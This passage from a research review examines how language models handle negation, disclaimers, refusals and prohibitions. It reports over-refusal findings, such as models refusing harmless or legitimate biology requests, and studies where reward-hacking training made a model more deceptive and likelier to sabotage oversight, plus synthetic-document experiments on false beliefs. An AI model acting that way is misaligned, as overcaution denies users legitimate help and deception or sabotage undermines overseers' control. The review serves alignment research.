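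Later results are mixed. According to Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that putting a fixed string in front of useful documents helped a model answer questions about them, although "useful" there depended on how often documents about the subject appeared. Slocum and colleagues found that the apparent source of a false claim made little difference. The model learned what the tags meant from thousands of questions in the same training run, whereas the effect of a plain English disclaimer depends on what the model learned about such warnings earlier. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial datasets, so it is still unclear whether ordinary training data teaches models to discount unreliable text.

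### Inoculation prompting

A plain-English instruction that asks for an unwanted behaviour during training can limit how much the model learns that behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish after the instruction was removed, but it still often wrote in capitals.

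The method also reduced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. For this test, the instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". A similar prompt that didn't mention the fault had no such effect, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training text less surprising, leaving the model less to learn. The loss example shows how this could work. If an instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 2% to 90%, the upward push on its logit falls from $0.98\eta$ to $0.10\eta$. In a concurrent paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), how strongly a prompt brought out a trait before training predicted the effect of training with that prompt. Some prompts brought out more of the trait than the training data contained, and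 training then reduced the trait. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that the prompts it tested against emergent misalignment often failed to elicit the bad behaviour, possibly because the models refused harmful requests.

"The next sentence is false" does little to make "Ilse Varga won" less surprising, because countless false sentences could follow. This may be one reason why disclaimers do so little to prevent false beliefs, but it can't be the only one. Disclaimers that summarised the false claim should have made the rest of the document more predictable, yet they worked no better for plausible claims. The fact tags also indicated what was coming, and the model still partly believed the false claims when it trained only on documents.

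The instruction to pretend that a claim is true is closer to an inoculation prompt, since it asks for the false answers. But for plausible claims, it prevented belief only in conversations, not in documents, so the format must matter too. Inoculation also suppresses traits without erasing them, since Tan and colleagues found that other prompts could bring them back fairly easily.

### The length of the attention path

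Distance may also affect what the model computes as it reads. "Not" is close to the phrase it denies, and early layers copy its signal onto nearby words. The signal from a disclaimer at the top of an article has to reach each claim across hundreds of tokens. If the disclaimer barely changes the vectors at "Ilse Varga won", the training update will be almost the same as without it.

This is compatible with the loss-based explanation and would account for the spread. The update would carry over to contexts without the disclaimer because the model's vectors at the claim's words were nearly the same with and without it.

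One objection is that models apply disclaimers when asked, so the long path must exist. They can reverse most of their answers to factual questions when told it is "opposite day", and some are quite sensitive to a source's stated reliability. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Gemma model followed a wrong suggestion 1.3% of the time when the prompt described the source as 20% reliable and 58.6% of the time when the stated reliability was 90%. The figures for Claude were 2.6% and 20.3%, and GPT-5.4's rate changed little.

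The objection shows that models can use a distant disclaimer, but not that they use it at every word of a training document. When a model answers a question about reliability, its attention heads can improve the answer by retrieving the warning. Retrieving it may help very little in predicting the next word of an article about cakes, because the article continues in the same way whether or not it is true.

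Even an explicit request doesn't always work. *The SMeL Test* (2025) told models to ignore an unreliable source when summarising two texts. When one text came from Reuters and the other from an unknown source, the unreliable text still influenced 43% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, both older models.

Distance can't be the whole explanation either, because nearby disclaimers can also fail. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions and measured how the hints changed the log-odds of the suggested answer. They tested small versions of Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, which both reasoned before answering.

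| Hint | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| A professor thinks the answer is not X | −3.1 | −1.5 |
| A malicious actor trying to mislead you thinks the answer is X | about +0.44 | about +0.44 |
| My dog thinks the answer is X | +2 or more | +2 or more |

The explicit "not" divided the odds of the suggested answer by about 22 in Qwen and 4.5 in Gemma. The warning about the malicious actor was in the same sentence as the suggestion, yet the suggestion still multiplied the odds by about 1.5.

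The case is even clearer when the prompt describes a source as correct 0% of the time. If that source picks X, X must be wrong, so the hint implies the same thing as "the answer is not X". Both models still moved towards X. Applying a statement about the source to the answer takes an extra inference, which these models often fail to make. Guo and colleagues tested only small models, so larger ones may do better.

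### How to separate the explanations

In most texts, a denial that changes the claim's words is also close to them. To separate the effects of wording and distance, an experimenter could vary them independently, train a model on each version with the same number of documents, and then ask each model what Ilse Varga won.

| Training text | Prediction if the wording matters | Prediction if the distance matters |
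|---|---|---|
| A disclaimer at the top of the page, and later "Ilse Varga won the Tarn Prize" | false answer | false answer |
| "This is false: Ilse Varga won the Tarn Prize" | false answer | no false answer |
| "Ilse Varga did not, (a long aside), win the Tarn Prize" | no false answer | false answer |
| "Ilse Varga did not win the Tarn Prize" | no false answer | no false answer |

The two middle rows are the most informative. If both produced some false answers, wording and distance would both matter. The last row is also worth running because "is not" gave a weak result as a tag.

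Nobody appears to have causally traced how a disclaimer affects what a model learns from a document. Ding's attention-blocking experiments trace corrections in a prompt, where no learning takes place. The gradient comparisons of Krasheninnikov and colleagues and the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, are measurements rather than interventions. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* uses the lens to check whether words such as "false" and "wrong" surface in the middle layers. They did when the original model read a false fact in the tag, but not after training. This suggests that the trained model no longer flags the fact as false, but it doesn't show what the model's answer depends on.

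A causal trace could compare the training gradients for the same document with and without attention from the claim's words to the disclaimer, also blocking indirect routes through the words in between. If the gradients were nearly identical, the disclaimer had hardly affected what the model learned from the claim, as the attention-path explanation predicts. If they differed substantially and the model still learned the false answer, information from the disclaimer had reached the claim's words but had not stopped the update from spreading.

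## Refusals, prohibitions and negated requests

Safety work involves three uses of negation that make different demands on a model. A refusal is something the model writes, such as "I cannot help with that", and it can respond to a request that contains no negation. A prohibition is an instruction the model receives, such as "Do not mention the merger", and obeying it means keeping something out of the output. A preventive request asks about something harmful in order to avoid it, as in "How do I avoid mixing these cleaners?" To answer it, the model has to recognise that "avoid" makes a dangerous-sounding request safe.

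### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

Arditi and colleagues (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024) found that refusals in chat models depend largely on one direction in the residual stream. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests. It represents whether the model is about to refuse rather than whether the text contains "not", so it is not a negation direction.

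A model can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it, which suggests that the refusal direction doesn't simply represent harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the vectors at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. When a model had wrongly refused harmless requests, their vectors lay closer to those of other harmless requests at the first position, but closer to those of refused harmful requests at the second.

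The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average vectors for harmful and harmless requests at the earlier position. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction is only about 0.1. Zhao and colleagues then asked models whether a request, such as one for a cake recipe, could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left "No" in place. This shows that the two directions have different effects. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because "No" is also a word of refusal, which that direction might promote whatever the model's judgement.

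Different kinds of refusal also have somewhat different directions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds, including refusals of harmful, incomplete and impossible requests. Most pairs had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of the directions still increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its reply. Similarly, many kinds of refusal shared a core of sparse features, while other features were specific to a style or subject.

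The harm signal that feeds a refusal may be narrow. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of OLMo-3's internal vectors between 42 matched pairs of requests. As the swaps covered more of the model's moral representations, its moral judgements changed more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction produced. About three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral representations. Refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, drew on broader moral content.

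### Alarming words

If refusal depends on a narrow harm signal, a harmless request might be refused just because it contains an alarming word. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added an unrelated alarming word to the end of each of 130 requests that eight models had all answered. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-4B, they appended the ten words with the strongest effect to harmless requests that the model almost never refused. The refusal rate was 37 points higher than with neutral words.

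In nearly 99% of those refusals, the reply treated the added word as part of the request. The refusals therefore don't quite prove that the model ignores meaning, since it may have misread the odd word as changing what the user wanted rather than refusing automatically.

An alarming word affects refusal mostly indirectly. In Qwen3.5-4B, the change in the vector at the word's position is specific to that word and barely predicts refusal. Just before the reply, different alarming words shift the vector in much the same direction. Direct attention to the word contributes only 1% of this shift, while late MLP layers write 73% of it. In Gemma, "not" also has almost no direct effect on the final position, but that was a different measurement in a different model, so it doesn't show that the two signals take the same route.

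Zhang and colleagues also tested 24 words that they expected to reduce refusals, including words suggesting defence, education and containment. No group of words did so, and the containment words raised refusals by 7.5 points. A model that treated protective words as signs that a request was safe should have refused less often. However, a protective word added to the end of a request does not negate anything in it, unlike "avoid" in the question about cleaners.

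### Tests of excessive refusal

The best-known test of excessive refusal is XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023. According to *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), it has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The safe prompts use alarming words in harmless ways, such as "kill a process", an example from *CourtGuard* (2026). *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports a similar case in which Qwen3 refused to explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, on the grounds that killing "in any form is illegal and unethical". The same reply offered to help the user improve at the game, so the model had evidently detected the context but still refused.

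Some newer systems do well on XSTest. For example, a safety classifier in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) wrongly flags 4.8% of the safe prompts. But models still refuse many legitimate requests on harder subjects. In *RefusalBench* (2026), three models refused more than half of a set of legitimate biology research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of them but only 51.9% of the borderline requests, so its refusal rate did not simply increase with risk.

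None of these results isolates negated requests. The closest breakdown is in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025), which extends XSTest to 12 types of prompt. One type asks about doing harm to prevent harm, such as whether to kill a neighbour who is planning a mass shooting. The table gives the percentage of safe prompts that each model fully or partly refused.

| Type of safe prompt | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 | Qwen2-VL | DeepSeek-Coder |
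|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to prevent harm | 0 | 8.6 | 2.9 | 28.6 |
| Translating an alarming sentence | 2.9 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Harmless target ("strangle" Christmas lights) | 0 | 4.0 | 40.0 | 8.0 |
| Harmless setting (a boxing punch) | 16.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 |
| All 12 types | 3.9 | 5.4 | 27.4 | 21.1 |

(The text of the paper gives 57.2% as Qwen2-VL's overall rate, but that is its rate for role-play prompts in the same table.)

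Qwen2-VL refused the preventive prompts far less often than the others, while DeepSeek-Coder refused them somewhat more often. There were only 35 preventive prompts, so 28.6% is just ten refusals. These prompts are also a poor substitute for "How do I avoid mixing these cleaners?", because they still ask whether to commit a violent act. A proper test would pair each preventive request with its harmful counterpart and with a harmless request containing the same alarming words.

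The labels in safety datasets may add to the problem. *GLiGuard* (2026) found prompts labelled harmful even though the word "avoid" signalled a safe intention. Training a model on many such labels would teach it to disregard "avoid".

### Does "not" reach the harm signal?

No study appears to have traced a negation cue into the parts of a model that produce refusals, so any account of how negation and refusal connect is inferred from separate experiments.

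In "How do I avoid mixing these cleaners?", "avoid" comes before the alarming words, so attention can carry its signal to them and then to the end of the request. If the signal works like that of "not" in factual questions, it has to arrive there early enough, and be strong enough, to change the harmfulness representation. In "Mixing these cleaners is something I want to avoid", "avoid" comes last. If the model attends only to earlier tokens, its vectors at "mixing" and "cleaners" contain no information about "avoid", and it has to combine them with "avoid" later. "Avoid" might also behave differently from "not" because it expresses negation through its meaning rather than its grammar.

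An experimenter could change only the information that later tokens receive from "avoid", then measure the activation along the harmfulness direction at the end of the request and along the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. If "avoid" had no effect on the harmfulness measurement, that measurement would depend on the request's other words. If "avoid" shifted it toward harmless and the model still refused, the error would be in the step that produces the refusal.

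Evidence from moral questions suggests that small models could fail at the earlier step. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models whether they agreed with statements such as "They should do it" and "They should not do it" in 14 dilemmas. Four small open models agreed with the affirmative version 24% of the time and disagreed with the negated version 77% of the time, which means they agreed with the negated version about 23% of the time. On average, "not" made almost no difference to how often they agreed.

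Disagreeing with both versions can be consistent if an act is permissible but not required. However, human coders found almost no replies that took this position. Most of the commercial models were more stable. Elkins and Chun note that they tested judgements about other people's conduct, not obedience to instructions.

### Forbidden words

*Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found at least one negative instruction in about 31% of prompts embedded in software. Such an instruction usually has to name the thing it forbids, which could make that thing more likely to appear.

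*Don't Think of the White Bear*, by Mann and colleagues, reports this kind of rebound. After an instruction not to mention a word $X$, the researchers inserted filler text and measured

$$\Delta s(\ell) = \log_2 p(X \mid \ell) - \mu_{\text{base}}$$

where $\ell$ is the relative length of the filler and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ is the average log-probability of $X$ after the longest fillers. A positive value means that $X$ is more probable than it is after a long filler. Rebound was strongest with filler related to the topic and weakest with repetition. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or none. When the researchers switched off attention heads one at a time, they found that early layers tended to suppress $X$ and that the heads which promoted it most were mainly in layers 12 to 17.

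These results are hard to interpret because the baseline is the same prohibition followed by more text, rather than a prompt without the prohibition. $X$ may be more probable after a short filler simply because the prompt has just mentioned it. A positive score therefore doesn't show that the prohibition made the model more likely to produce $X$.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, made that comparison in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The test used 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris", with and without an instruction not to use the word. Let $P_0$ be the probability of the word without the prohibition. The probability of a violation was roughly

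$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76P_0}}$$

This rises from about 5% when the word was very unlikely anyway to about 45% when it was almost certain. In the actual samples, the model broke the rule 5% of the time when $P_0$ was below 0.2 and 44% of the time when $P_0$ was at least 0.8.

The prohibition usually lowered the word's probability, but raised it in about one prompt in six. The increase occurred in 27% of failures, where the model's most likely answer broke the rule, and in 13% of successes. Where the word had been very likely, the prohibition lowered its probability by 0.90 on average in successes but only 0.19 in failures. Part of that gap follows from the definition of failure, since a word that appears must have kept a high probability.

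Successes and failures diverged in the last six layers, 22 to 27. MLP layers pushed towards the forbidden word and attention pushed against it, but their combined effect favoured the forbidden word more in failures. The amount of attention to "Do not" and to the forbidden word was almost the same in successes and failures. As with the question about Madrid, the model seems to register the negation and then correct too weakly. However, late attention helped to enforce the rule in Rana's experiment, whereas Zhou and colleagues improved the base version of this model by switching off its late attention heads.

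A forbidden concept also remains detectable inside the model. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect 17 kinds of concept. At the last token, a forbidden concept was easier to detect than one the prompt didn't evoke, but the difference peaked in the first few layers and then shrank. When the prompt mentioned the concept without forbidding it, the difference stayed large in later layers. The prohibition therefore seems to weaken the concept in those layers without removing it. Averaged over all tokens, the difference for a forbidden concept was more persistent, but this average includes the tokens that name the concept.

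Prohibitions can also work very well. In *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), models played Taboo in Italian, describing a word without using five related words or their variants. Gemma 3-4B followed the rules in 91.2% of descriptions, compared with 34.0% when it wasn't told which words to avoid. GPT-OSS-20B rose from 24.7% to 72.2% without reasoning, and reached 97.4% when it reasoned before answering. These gains are evidence against the idea that naming forbidden words mainly makes models more likely to use them. They also show that reasoning can help the same model obey a prohibition. The studies of negated questions didn't compare the same model with and without reasoning.

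### Positive and negative instructions

Developers can often state a rule positively or negatively. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models several versions of the same requirement, that an answer be exactly $N$ words long.

| Instruction | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5 |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1 |
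| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9 |

The bottom three instructions in the table did worse than the plain positive one, but they differ from it in more than negation. In a control experiment with nine models, compliance was 54.9% for the positive instruction, 33.8% for the last instruction in the table, and 36.7% for a positive instruction with the number at the end of the sentence. Moving the number therefore lowered compliance almost as much as switching to the last instruction did.

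The apparent successes with double negation in the second and third rows are weak evidence that models process negation well. Both rows contain the phrase "exactly N words", and their two negatives cancel out, so a model that ignored both negatives would still comply.

A negative instruction may also leave open what the model should do instead. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) tested instructions meant to stop an assigned personality trait from influencing answers to unrelated questions. An instruction that stated where the trait applied and what to do elsewhere worked better than one that only prohibited that influence.

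### Warnings about conduct in training data

Developers may also train a model on text that describes bad conduct in order to forbid it. No study seems to have directly compared how much a model learns the prohibition with how much it learns the conduct. The closest evidence is about reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored.

Training a model on the conduct itself can have broad effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to hack its rewards also became more deceptive about its tool use and more likely to sabotage oversight. Both tendencies declined in a version without the reward hacking. But this training rewarded the conduct, unlike a warning, which describes and condemns it.

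*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) distinguishes a model's stated views about a behaviour from the effects of learning that behaviour. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents describing reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this view much more often, even under adversarial prompting and in debate, but it still became more broadly misaligned when it learned to hack. Inoculation prompts that presented hacking as acceptable kept misalignment close to the level in models that had never learned to hack.

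These documents excused the conduct rather than forbidding it, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about warnings. But it suggests that a model could learn to state a prohibition that has little influence on what the model learns from examples.

The form of the warning probably matters. "An assistant must not delete the logs" trains a model to predict "not" before "delete". A full transcript of an assistant deleting the logs, under the heading "Never do this", trains it to predict the harmful actions in the format it will later use. If models learn conduct from training text despite warnings, as they learn plausible false claims despite disclaimers, the transcript is riskier. But disclaimers did weaken belief in egregious falsehoods, and warnings may likewise work better against obviously bad conduct.

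To find out, researchers could train one copy of a model on the written rule, another on the transcript with its warning, and a third on the transcript alone. They would then need to ask each copy whether deleting the logs was allowed and also give it a task in which deleting them was useful, because a model could state the rule correctly and still break it.
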